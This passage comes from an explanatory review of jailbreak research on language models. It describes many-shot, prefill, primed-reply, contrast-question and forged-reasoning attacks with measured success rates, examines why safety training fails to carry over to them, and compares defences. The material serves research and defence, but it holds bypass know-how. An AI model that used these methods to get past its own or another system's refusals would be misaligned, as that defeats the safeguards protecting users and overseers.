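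The comparison also does not show whether developers could block harmful patterns while preserving useful ones, because the base model used in the ordinary tasks had no refusal training and none of the questions warranted a refusal.

### Does length alone weaken refusals?

Adding examples makes a prompt longer, so the apparent effect of the examples could be due to length. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tried to separate the two. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful exchanges of different lengths, so that the same amount of text held 128, 512 or 2,048 exchanges. They tested open-weight Llama and Qwen models on 50 harmful requests.

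Attack success depended much more on the length of the text than on the number of exchanges. On the Llama models, harmless exchanges worked at least as well as harmful ones, and even meaningless filler text worked. Success peaked early, at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, then fell and rose again near the maximum length, a pattern that a power law in the number of exchanges doesn't predict.

However, the main tests also put a malicious instruction at the start of the prompt. When a safe instruction replaced it, the attack mostly failed, though it succeeded somewhat more often near the maximum length. The filler may therefore have made the models more likely to follow the malicious instruction, which would be a different effect from copying a pattern.

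Kim and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Before tuning, harmful examples led to more harmful answers than harmless examples did, as in-context learning would predict. After tuning, the model was more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones. Perhaps a long run of harmful exchanges triggered refusals in the tuned model, while harmless examples did not.

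In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined a harmful request with long, harmless text on a related subject, adding no example replies or malicious instruction. They tested four models on 80 requests from HarmBench. The success rate rose from 24% to 59% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 24% to 43% on Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 23% to 29% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. On Mistral 7B it fell from 58% to 55% even though the model refused less often, apparently because the long text made it worse at carrying out the request.

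Shah and colleagues call context length itself a main cause of weaker safety, but their own controls show that the content of the text and the position of the request also matter. On Llama, unrelated text had much less effect than related text. Attacks also succeeded less often when the request came after the long text. Many-shot prompts put the request last, so context length probably explains only a small part of their success.

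Length also can't explain why examples about discrimination failed in Anthropic's test while a mixture of examples succeeded. Kim and colleagues, however, found no consistent advantage for variety. They suggested this might be because their examples came from public datasets, which may have contained little that was new to the models. The safest reading is that long text can weaken refusals on some models, and that the content of the examples has an additional effect that varies in size between models.

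### Do examples still work on newer models?

Many-shot jailbreaking in its plain form appears to work less well than it did in 2024. In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it on eight models from 2024 and 2025 to compare it with their own method. It succeeded on 6.7% of HarmBench requests on average, and on none with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B.

Two reasoning models had the highest rates, 23.5% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and 14% for QwQ-32B. The ordinary Llama 3 70B scored 2%. Reasoning may have made these models easier to steer, but the extra training could also have made them less likely to refuse, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

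These rates depend heavily on the test. Miao and colleagues counted an answer only if the judge gave it the top score for harm, and measured 11% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Shah and colleagues, who also ran many-shot jailbreaking as a comparison, measured 50% on the same model with requests from the same benchmark but a different judge. The size of the apparent decline since 2024 is therefore uncertain.

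In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) tested OpenAI models up to GPT-5.4 for the AI security company Adversa AI. GPT-5.4 never complied when they gave it a few harmful examples as ordinary questions and answers, but it complied in 58% of 50 attempts when they put the same content into an abstract exercise that didn't resemble a conversation. Training seems to have made the model resistant to the familiar form of the attack, but not to the influence of examples in general.

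The researchers then adjusted the attack step by step on the same five requests until it worked every time. On HarmBench, that version succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with none when they asked directly. The 24% figure is a better guide to how the attack would do on a new request, because they hadn't tuned it to the HarmBench requests.

Six of the ten OpenAI models surveyed never complied, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and all the "pro" versions, which use more computation on each answer. The other four complied in roughly 2% to 15% of attempts. They included GPT-5.4, so newer models were not always safer.

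*Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (Addagada, 2026) tested a version of this attack on two Google models from 2025. On 30 HarmBench requests, the success rate rose from 0% to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 3% to 80% for the smaller Flash-Lite. On 30 requests about financial crime, it reached 100% for Flash and 97% for Flash-Lite. Each figure comes from a single run, and the margin of error on Flash-Lite's 80% runs from 63% to 91%, though even the low end is far above the 3% without the attack. In a repeat run, a judge from another company agreed with 93% of the verdicts.

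Addagada points out that Polyakov and Kuznetsov's HarmBench figure is based on only 20 different requests, so the contrast between Google's models and OpenAI's is rough. It is also unclear how much of the effect on Gemini came from examples. Addagada's examples were all harmless, whereas GPT-5.4 had complied only when some were harmful. Addagada didn't test the unusual format without examples, so the format may have caused most of the effect.

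When Addagada required the answer in Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, the attack succeeded less often in 11 of 12 comparisons, even though models often refuse less reliably outside English. Some answers were too vague to count as harmful. In other cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored the language instruction and replied in English, often without giving the harmful answer.

### When an earlier reply is on the same subject

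A single earlier reply can also influence the next one. Suppose the conversation history shows the cinema's assistant hinting that someone in uniform has been lying about the night ferry, and the visitor then asks it to say more. The hint doesn't reveal the ending, but a fuller reply would naturally come closer to doing so, and a refusal would now be inconsistent with the earlier reply.

Miao and colleagues tested this kind of priming by inserting a mildly harmful reply that the model had never written. With one attempt per request, their method succeeded on an average of 78.8% of HarmBench requests across the eight models. When they removed the inserted reply and the follow-up question that depended on it, the average fell to 48.5%.

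The difference of about 30 points is the best estimate of what priming added, although it combines the effects of the reply and the follow-up. Rewording the original request was already an effective jailbreak and accounted for the remaining 48.5%. The difference ranged from 14 points on QwQ-32B to 46 on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The content of the earlier reply mattered more than its agreeable tone. When Miao and colleagues replaced that reply with a sentence that only agreed to help, average success was 40.5%. When they put the whole conversation into one user message without role labels, success remained close to 75%. As in Anthropic's experiments with labels, the models responded to text that read like an earlier reply even when the chat format didn't mark it as one.

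A law based on the number of examples doesn't fully describe this effect, because that number is only one measure of how strongly a context points towards an answer. On a recent model, one related reply had far more effect than many unrelated ones. GPT-4o's answers also shared few phrases with the inserted replies, which suggests that it was adding material of its own rather than simply copying the earlier text.

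### When the reply has already begun

Prefill is the limiting case of response conditioning. Examples and earlier replies make a compliant opening more probable, but the model still has to produce that opening itself. With prefill, someone else has written it. The probability of a compliant reply can be split into two parts:

P(compliant reply | context) = P(opening | context) × P(rest | context, opening)

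Suppose a model begins its answer with a compliant phrase once in 1,000 attempts, and after such a beginning completes the harmful answer 80% of the time. An ordinary request then succeeds in 0.08% of attempts. Examples in the prompt can gradually raise the chance of a compliant beginning, and probably the chance of completion as well. Prefill supplies the compliant phrase, so the success rate rises to 80%, and the model can avoid giving the harmful answer only by changing course after that beginning.

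In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI measured how often models give harmful answers when the opening of the answer is already written for them. They tested 50 open-weight models on 179 clearly harmful requests, using 23 kinds of opening with five variants of each. An attack counted as successful only if two separate judges, neither of which saw the opening, both rated the answer as strongly harmful. For nearly all the recent large models, at least one of the 115 openings worked on close to 100% of requests. The most effective single kind of opening, counting all five variants, worked on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for several others, including Kimi-K2-Thinking.

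With that many attempts, repetition alone can produce a high figure, so the FAR.AI researchers also sent each request 115 times without prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests, so prefill could add at most 17 percentage points. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused much more reliably without prefill, so their results are stronger evidence that the prefill itself matters.

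Reasoning gave some models partial protection. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant of the large recent models, but 75% of requests still succeeded with at least one opening. A model that reasons before it answers has more opportunity to reconsider, though Kimi-K2-Thinking also reasons and did much worse. Attacks succeeded even more often when the openings were adapted to a particular reasoning model. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family, and among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models the larger ones were less resistant.

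## Why does safety training not carry over to these prompts?

Models that almost always refuse a plain request will often answer it when it comes as an inversion prompt or with examples, even though these forms, unlike prefill, leave the model free to refuse from the first word. Researchers have proposed several explanations. Safety training may conflict with the model's other training goals, or cover too few kinds of prompt. It may change only the first few words of a reply. The model may infer from the context what kind of character is replying, or it may misidentify who wrote the text it is given. Most experiments test one of these explanations at a time, on different prompts and models, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the reasons "insufficiently understood".

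### Conflicting aims and gaps in coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two ways safety training can fail. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can set the first two aims against the third. The second is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a much smaller range of requests than the model can handle, so if a harmful request arrives in a form that the model understands but safety training missed, the model answers it like any other.

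Both explanations could apply to the visitor who asks the cinema's assistant for a spoiler-free summary and its opposite. Developers have trained the assistant to do what people ask, and stopping after the first summary would leave the request incomplete. Its refusal training may also have included only direct questions about how films end, and no requests for the opposite of a summary.

To test for competing objectives, the researchers used a jailbreak that asks the model to begin its reply with an agreeable opening. When they replaced that opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. A second jailbreak set rules for the reply that excluded a normal refusal. When they reversed those rules, the model gave no harmful answer to any request in the test set. Both jailbreaks worked only when the added instructions discouraged refusal, so the extra text alone doesn't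 explain the effect.

The tests of mismatched generalisation used requests encoded in a format that large models learn to read from ordinary training text. Encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded reply, as we would expect if safety training had never covered encoded requests. We can only infer that safety training has this gap, because outsiders can't inspect the training data of GPT-4 or Claude.

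The results from prompts that contain examples fit the idea of a gap in safety training coverage fairly well. In Polyakov and Kuznetsov's tests, GPT-5.4 resisted harmful examples in question-and-answer form but not in an abstract exercise. Anthropic's researchers found that swapping or replacing the user and assistant labels seemed to make many-shot jailbreaking more effective. They suggested that the altered prompts were less like the conversations in the model's safety training.

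But distance from the training data can't be all that matters. Sachdeva and colleagues found that their contrast questions worked less well with strange strings of characters added, and Addagada mostly got fewer harmful answers when asking for them in another language. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) is based on the opposite expectation, that attacks which fail separately can succeed in combination by taking the prompt beyond what safety training covers. Whether they do presumably depends on the combination, because an unfamiliar feature can get a request past safety training but can also make the task harder or the attack more obvious.

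Contrast questions look ordinary, so any gap in safety training must involve the way a harmful request depends on a protective one. Competing objectives would explain the questions' success just as well. A weakness of both explanations is their flexibility, because after a jailbreak works, it is easy to find an aim that conflicted with safety or a kind of prompt that training left out.

Further training could help show whether the cause is a gap in coverage or a conflict of aims. Suppose developers taught a model to refuse harmful contrast questions on some subjects, then tested it with harmful contrast questions on others. If the cause was a gap in coverage, the model should now refuse many of the new questions too. If it was a conflict of aims, the model should still answer wherever the protective half of the question gives it a strong reason to help. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argue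 that building larger models fixes neither problem, because the conflict lies in what developers train for and a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover.

### A refusal decided in the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They call this shallow safety alignment. After those tokens, a model with safety training behaves much like one without it.

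Researchers gave 330 harmful requests to chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B. Each model opened with one or two stock refusal phrases about 96% of the time. The researchers then tested the base versions, which had received no safety training, and wrote a few words of refusal at the start of each reply. Depending on the phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16% for Llama, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. In ordinary writing, a person who starts to refuse usually goes on refusing, and a base model has already learned to continue that way. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making it start with such a phrase.

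To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues went through a set of harmful answers and compared the chat and base models' predictions at each token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(token) × log [p(token) / q(token)]

*p* is the chat model's probability for a token, *q* is the base model's, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two options for each token. If the chat model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 96% and the base model gives it 5%, the divergence is about 2.7. If a later token has a probability of 50% in the chat model and 48% in the base model, the divergence is less than 0.001. In the real models, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than afterwards.

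Ordinary training methods could easily produce this pattern. People who write sample replies don't naturally write a harmful opening followed by a refusal. When developers instead train a model by scoring its own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so training never penalises how it would continue one.

Shallow alignment is the most direct explanation for why prefilling works. As Qi and colleagues prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack's success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. Shallow alignment also fits the paired form of inversion, where the safe advice comes first. By the time the model reaches the contrast, it is well past the tokens that safety training changed most. If this is why contrast questions work, they should work much less often when the user asks for the contrast first.

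The idea that a model will complete an answer once it has begun to comply explains less about why examples and earlier replies work. It implies that they only have to make a compliant opening likely, but in Miao and colleagues' experiments, the content of an earlier reply mattered more than its agreeable tone.

A good way to test for a cause is to change the training and see whether the weakness shrinks. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which the reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The resulting model differed from the base model further into the reply, and it was often more resistant to prefill, adversarial strings and repeated sampling. This is good evidence that shallowness contributes to the success of those three attacks. It is not direct evidence about contrast questions, which put pages of harmless text before the harmful part.

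Later work suggests that a model's internal state still reflects harm deep into a reply, even when the model keeps writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that opens an assistant turn partway through a reply and reading the model's internal state at that point. The longer a harmful reply had run, the more clearly a simple classifier could tell it from a harmless one. The signal was much weaker when read at the reply's ordinary words. The model seems to lack a link between this signal and stopping, because training has mostly attached refusal to the start of a turn.

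An early decision can be a good one. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, but its remedy keeps the decision near the start. The model first writes an assessment of the conversation, then a decision that governs the answer. Training changes the model most around the decision and very little afterwards. Unlike a stock phrase, an assessment could in principle cover what the second half of a contrast question will ask for.

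### Which character is replying?

A language model learns from text written by careful, careless, helpful and dishonest people. One can therefore treat it as a mixture of characters and suppose that the context changes each character's weight.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, built a theorem on this idea. They split a model's probabilities into a badly behaved part and a well behaved part:

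P(text) = *w* × P_bad(text) + (1 − *w*) × P_good(text)

The weight of the bad part before any prompt is *w*, and safety training makes it small. The theorem also assumes that the two parts stay distinguishable. When the bad part writes a series of sentences, each new sentence must on average be more probable under the bad part than under the good one, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities must average more than some positive number *β*.

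Under these assumptions, however small *w* is, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as the bad part alone. Each sentence of bad text raises the log odds of the bad part by at least *β* on average, so about log(1/*w*)/*β* such sentences are enough to give the two parts equal weight. Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama models and found that the models' probabilities moved towards those of the bad part as the prompt grew.

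The prompt that the theorem guarantees could be longer than the context window, and a filter outside the model could still stop the answer. Any set of probabilities can be written as a mixture of two parts, but the theorem assumes that the parts stay distinguishable sentence after sentence, which may not be true of a real model. Wolf and colleagues also treat the model as updating the weight of each part exactly as probability theory prescribes.

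Suppose the cinema's assistant could be one of two characters, a discreet one that protects endings and a compliant one that gives them away. After its training, the odds on the compliant character are 1 to 10,000. A visitor pastes in example replies that reveal endings, and each one doubles the odds. By Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence, the odds after *n* examples are 2^*n* to 10,000:

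| Examples | Odds on the compliant character | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 7 | 1 to 78 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1 to 9.8 | 9% |
| 13 | 1 to 1.2 | 45% |
| 14 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 20 | 105 to 1 | 99% |

After seven examples, the assistant still looks safe. After 14, the compliant character is the more likely one, and after 20 it is nearly certain. If better training had made the starting odds 10,000 times lower, at 1 to 100 million, the attacker would need only 13 more examples, or 27 in total, to make the compliant character the more likely one.

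Doubling is a cautious response to each example. A discreet assistant would never give away an ending, so a single genuine reply that did so should be enough to show that the assistant isn't discreet. But the visitor may have invented the reply, so a sensible reader would give it less weight.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of updating into a formula that can be fitted to real models, in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. The formula has terms for the starting weight of each behaviour, how probable an example is under each behaviour, and how efficiently the model learns from examples. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuning lowered the starting weight of harmful behaviour, but that behaviour still became dominant given enough examples.

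This agrees with Anthropic's finding that ordinary safety training raises the intercept of the power law without reducing its exponent. In the cinema example, training would lower the compliant character's starting odds, but each example would still double them. Arora and colleagues also trained small models on artificial data from five known sources, then fine-tuned them to favour one source. A small amount of fine-tuning changed how heavily the models weighted each source much more than it changed what they had learned about it. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs changed what they had learned as well. So training can change the underlying behaviour, even if it usually seems not to.

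### Does this updating produce the measured curve?

Plain Bayesian updating doesn't yield a power law. On a power law without a floor, every fourfold increase in the number of examples divides the negative log-likelihood by the same number. The table compares such a curve, with an exponent of 0.5, with the cinema example. It assumes that the compliant character always gives the ending and the discreet one never does:

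| Examples | Plain updating | Discounted updating | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 0.14 | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| 64 | almost 0 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 256 | almost 0 | 0.14 | 0.5 |

With plain updating, the negative log-likelihood falls slowly at first. Once the odds strongly favor the compliant character, each further example halves it, which is much faster than any power law. For it to follow a power law at that stage, the odds would have to grow by a fixed factor each time the number of examples doubled, rather than with each example.

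The column for discounted updating follows a proposal by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. In their formula, later examples count for less:

log odds = *b* + *γ* × *n*^(1 − *d*)

Here *b* is the logarithm of the starting odds, *γ* is the strength of the evidence and *d* is the discount. With no discount, the formula reduces to the plain case. With a discount of 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of the number of examples, so the cinema's visitor needs 177 examples, which is much closer to the prompt lengths in Anthropic's experiments.

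Bigelow and colleagues chose the discount's form because earlier experiments had found power laws, rather than deriving it from Bayes' rule, so their formula can't also explain why power laws appear. It doesn't give a strict power law for the reply either, since the discounted curve in the table also bends downwards. But it does predict when a model will switch from one behaviour to the other. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers from personalities such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.97.

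They also added a fixed vector to the model's activations, which made one of the personalities more or less likely. If the vector changes the starting odds and the examples supply evidence, the two effects should add up on the scale of log odds. The effects did add up within a moderate range of vector strengths, and the number of examples needed fell or rose depending on the vector's direction. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to a single curve, though the main tests involved only yes-or-no answers, and the formula stopped holding when the vector was too strong.

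Arora and colleagues accept that they haven't proved models to be Bayesian learners, because other formulas fit equally well. On seven instruction-tuned models, their Bayesian formula had an average error of 0.163, against 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve with no Bayesian justification. They also measured these errors on raw probabilities, where a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand hardly affects the error, though it would be a large change on the logarithmic scale that Anthropic used.

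Averaging might close part of the gap. Anthropic's curves combine many requests, and an example may carry more weight for some requests than for others. Suppose the negative log-likelihood falls exponentially for each request, but at different speeds. The easy requests soon stop contributing to the average and the stubborn ones remain, so the average falls more and more slowly. If the speeds follow a gamma distribution, a common bell-like curve with a long right tail, the average is exactly

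C × (1 + *n*/*n*₀)^(−*α*)

where *n*₀ sets the point at which the curve starts to fall. Apart from the floor, this is the variant of the power law that Anthropic's researchers found to fit better at low numbers of shots. It is only a mathematical possibility, but one could check it by plotting the curve for each request separately.

A power law can also appear without any inference about characters, as it does in the simplified attention model that Anthropic's researchers built. But that model always gives an exponent of 1, and the exponents they measured varied with the size of the language model, so it doesn't match the data in detail either.

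### The "Waluigi effect"

In 2023 Nardo drew on the idea of characters to argue on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, that training a model to have a desirable trait makes it easier to elicit the exact opposite. Nardo called this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's ill-natured counterpart in Nintendo's games. If the effect were real, refusal training would itself make inversion prompts more effective.

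Following a rule often does require knowing what would break it, and fiction is full of loyal servants who turn out to be traitors. But this shows only that the opposite behavior is available to the model. Testing whether training makes that behavior easier to reach requires comparing the model before and after training.

By Wolf and colleagues' formula, an attacker needs roughly log(1/*w*)/*β* sentences. Training reduces *w*, which raises that number. For the opposite to become easier to reach, that comparison would have to show *β* growing by a larger factor than log(1/*w*). In the cinema, worsening the compliant character's odds from 1:10,000 to 1:100,000,000 doubles the logarithm. The visitor would then need fewer examples than before only if each one multiplied the odds by more than four, instead of two.

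Wolf and colleagues report "preliminary indications" that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of safety training, makes bad behaviour more distinguishable. That would raise *β*, one of the two conditions for the Waluigi effect. They left the question for future work.

The measurements closest to the full comparison suggest the opposite. Anthropic found that safety training raises the intercept and leaves the exponent unchanged, which means a harmful reply is less probable after training than before at every number of examples. Arora and colleagues likewise found a lower starting weight and no sign that tuning had made the harmful behaviour easier to learn from examples. Both results concern prompts that contain examples. The equivalent experiment for inversion would measure how probable the harmful half of a contrast becomes as refusal training proceeds. The Waluigi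 effect should be strongest in that case.

Supporters of the *waluigi effect* mostly rely on anecdotes. The LessWrong wiki entry on it counts most chatbot jailbreaks as examples. It also cites purported screenshots from February 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, asked for a story about itself, wrote about a chatbot that wanted to break its rules. A model without safety training might write the same story, because the plot is familiar. And if most jailbreaks count as examples, no one can use the effect to predict which ones will work.

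Another argument for the effect, that conversations should drift towards the bad character, leaves out the evidence from good behaviour. The argument is that a double-dealing assistant can behave well for a while and then betray the user, whereas a sincere one never turns, so in the long run only betrayal seems irreversible. But each good reply makes the sincere character more likely. If a sincere assistant never spoils a film, a double-dealing one does so half the time, and the two are equally likely at first, then every reply without a spoiler doubles the odds in favour of the sincere one. After ten such replies the odds are 1,024 to 1, and the chance of ever seeing a spoiler has dropped from 50% to about 0.1%. Drift would need some further cause, such as a context window too short to hold the earlier replies.

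The LessWrong post *thoughts on the waluigi effect* offers a narrower objection. If a trait is simple and the training text already contains both the trait and its opposite, reinforcing the trait shouldn't make the opposite easier to elicit. Rudeness is presumably a trait of this kind. The effect is more plausible for a rule that first appears in the model's instructions, such as a ban on revealing one particular ending, but then the cause is the rule's presence in the prompt rather than training.

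### Who wrote the text?

In the Bayesian example, the visitor's pasted replies count as evidence because the model treats them, at least partly, as things an assistant said. If it treated them as the visitor's own typing, they would reveal nothing about the assistant's character, and the odds would stay at 1 to 10,000. Role tags are supposed to show the model who is speaking, but in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue that models mostly judge this by how the text sounds.

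Researchers placed each of a set of ordinary web text passages inside five role tags: system, user, assistant, tool output and the model's own reasoning. They then trained simple classifiers to read the role from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same in every role, the classifiers could learn only how the tags affected that activity.

Next they applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without tags and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text, so the wrong tag made almost no difference. In a larger test on four models, text in a user's style still scored between 76% and 88% as user text when it was tagged as tool output.

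To test whether this confusion affects safety, the researchers added forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests. The forgery imitated the target model's reasoning and argued for complying. They tested six OpenAI models, which gave harmful answers to at most 4% of the requests without the forgery. The attack's success rate was above 80% on o4-mini and the two open-weight gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% on the GPT-5 models.

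They then had another model rewrite each forgery to keep the argument but remove the characteristic style. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered by comparison. Forgeries with plainly absurd reasons worked 60% of the time, and those with plausible reasons 63%. If the models had been weighing the text as a user's argument, the absurd versions should have done much worse. This is the cleanest experiment behind any of the explanations, because it changes the supposed cause but keeps the request and the argument. A rewrite can alter more than style, but the classifiers' results support the researchers' account, since the forged text's average score as reasoning fell from 79% to 29% after the rewrite.

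The readings also predicted success before the model began writing. Among 626 attempts, those with the least confusion succeeded 9% of the time and those with the most succeeded 90% of the time. This range partly reflects the difference between original and rewritten forgeries. Success also rose with confusion, from 2% to 70%, in 1,000 attempts to hijack an AI agent through a web page. In these attempts, the researchers varied how the page introduced a command but kept the command the same.

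Ye and colleagues list false histories of compliance, as in many-shot jailbreaking, among the attacks that impersonate a trusted role, but they didn't test this kind of attack. Other results are consistent with role confusion. Anthropic's attack worked with swapped labels, and Miao and colleagues' inserted replies still worked without any role labels. Researchers could test the idea directly by rewriting the replies in a many-shot prompt so that they kept their harmful content but no longer sounded like an assistant. If role confusion matters, the attacker should then need more examples. If the model is only copying a pattern of questions and answers, the rewriting should make little difference.

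Role confusion does little to explain inversion. A user who asks for a summary and its opposite isn't pretending to be anyone else, and a model that identified every speaker perfectly could still write both.

### Which explanation fits which prompts?

Shallow alignment, combined with either a gap in coverage or a conflict of aims, seems to best explain why contrast questions work. The model has a good reason to begin answering, and its training has given it little practice in stopping when the answer turns harmful. Sachdeva and colleagues nearly eliminated the problem by telling models to check a request for harmful intent before answering. This suggests the models could recognise the harm but didn't check for it unless told to. *Any-Depth Alignment* found much the same for harmful replies already under way.

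A change of character seems less likely to explain why contrast questions work, since a conscientious safety adviser might also describe both what to do and what a criminal would do. One could test this by following an answered contrast question with a plain harmful request on another subject. If the first answer had made a compliant character more likely, the model should refuse the second request less often than usual. Prompts that set up two voices fit the character explanation better because they describe the second character outright instead of building up evidence for it.

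When a prompt contains example replies, inference over characters best explains why the effect grows as examples accumulate and why safety training delays it without stopping it. Role confusion could explain why a model accepts invented replies as evidence. Bayesian updating can also accommodate Miao and colleagues' finding that one earlier reply on the same subject can have a large effect, since a single piece of evidence may be strong.

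The compliant-character explanation fits Kim and colleagues' long prompts less well, because harmless exchanges and even meaningless filler helped the attack on the Llama models. Filler is not evidence of a compliant character, and a run of harmless exchanges should, if anything, count slightly against one. The malicious instruction at the start of those prompts could have set the character by itself, but that doesn't explain why adding filler made the models more likely to obey it. A gap in coverage explains this more easily, if safety training included few conversations that long.

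## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Developers can defend a model by screening or changing the prompt, making the model reason about a request before it answers, training it differently, or checking the reply as the model writes it. These defences usually require extra computation or cause over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests. Researchers report the benefits more often than these drawbacks. They also tend to test a defence on attacks written without knowledge of it, which makes the defence look stronger than it would be against attacks designed to get past it.

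### Screening and changing the prompt

A perplexity filter blocks prompts that don't look like ordinary writing. Perplexity is the negative log-likelihood in another form:

perplexity = exp(average negative log-likelihood per token)

A prompt has a perplexity of 20 if a model gives each of its tokens a probability of one in 20. Random characters score far higher, so a filter with a suitable threshold can catch jailbreaks such as GCG that rely on them. Contrast questions are written in normal English, and when Sachdeva and colleagues put a perplexity filter in front of five models, it didn't change their questions' success rate on any model or test set.

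They tried six other existing defences and two of their own. The table averages their results over the three test sets:

| Defence | What it does | Success on four open-weight models | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 54% | 73% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks improbable text | 54% | 73% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the prompt | 41% | 53% |
| Safety system prompt | Adds standing instructions to be safe | 32% | 43% |
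| Self-reminder | Surrounds the prompt with a reminder to respond responsibly | 31% | 35% |
| Example refusals | Shows the model declining harmful requests | 24% | 51% |
| SafeDecoding | Changes how the software picks tokens, after extra fine-tuning | 22% | not tested |
| SmoothLLM | Randomly alters several copies of the prompt and checks whether the model refuses most of them | 10% | not tested |
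| Intent-aware reasoning | Makes the model identify the user's intent first | 5% | 0% |
| Reverse thinking | Makes the model consider what its answer could enable | 4% | 1% |

Paraphrasing does little because it preserves the prompt's meaning, which is what makes a contrast question work. Reminders and safety prompts help more, but their effect varies by model. The safety system prompt cut the attack's success rate from 37% to 9% on Llama 2 7B Chat, but only from 51% to 39% on Gemma 2 9B.

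SmoothLLM was the best of the seven existing defences, but even its results varied a lot between models. With SmoothLLM in place, no contrast question succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B, while 24% succeeded on Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 8B had also become much harder to attack when the researchers added GCG's strings to their questions. Perhaps it tends to refuse any prompt that contains garbled text, in which case it would probably refuse harmless ones too. SmoothLLM also has to run the model several times per request, and Sachdeva and colleagues point out that its random changes to the prompt can destroy information the model needs to answer helpfully.

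Many-shot prompts are also readable text, and the choice of defence made an even bigger difference against them. Anthropic's researchers tested two defences on Claude 2.0, using 205-shot prompts that asked for help with deception. Without a defence, these prompts succeeded 61% of the time. Putting examples of refusals before the user's message lowered the rate to 54%, while putting warnings about jailbreaks before and after it lowered the rate to 2%. Shorter prompts gave similar results.

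The Bayesian account of example replies would predict that the refusals have little effect. If each pasted spoiler doubled the odds of the cinema's compliant character and each refusal halved them, the visitor could cancel out ten refusals at the start by adding ten more spoilers, which is easy in a prompt with room for hundreds.

The warnings worked better than the refusals, but the test doesn't show why. It may be because the warnings state a rule, while the refusals only add examples, or because part of the warning comes after the request, just before the model replies. Anthropic's researchers left the effect on ordinary use for later work. A warning about long series of examples could make a model worse at translation or formatting, where people have good reasons to supply them.

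Position does seem to matter. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* adds a single refusal at the end of the prompt, and explains its success by how examples affect the model's internal activity. As the number of harmful examples grows, the model's internal state at the end of a fixed harmful request moves from a region typical of harmful requests towards one typical of harmless requests. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it had crossed into the harmless region by 16 examples. The theory treats each harmful example as a small step of harmful training, and the added refusal as a large step in the other direction.

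The observation about drift is useful, but the explanation of the defence needs correcting. The added refusal can only affect the state in which the model begins its reply, because these models process text from left to right and later text cannot change how they have already represented the request.

### Making the model reason about the request

Sachdeva and colleagues designed two defences of their own, both of which instruct the model to reason before answering. With intent-aware reasoning, the model breaks the request into parts, identifies what the user is trying to achieve, and refuses if the aim is malicious. With reverse thinking, the model starts from the possible answers, considers what harm each could enable, and refuses if an answer looks harmful, however the user phrased the request.

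Across all five models, intent-aware reasoning cut the success rate of contrast questions from 57% to 4%, and reverse thinking cut it to 3%. Intent-aware reasoning worked better on Llama 2 7B Chat, where the rate was 2% compared with 7% for reverse thinking, but worse on Phi-3 mini, where it was 13% compared with 5%. The 13% rate fits the earlier sign that Phi-3 mini is worse at identifying intent.

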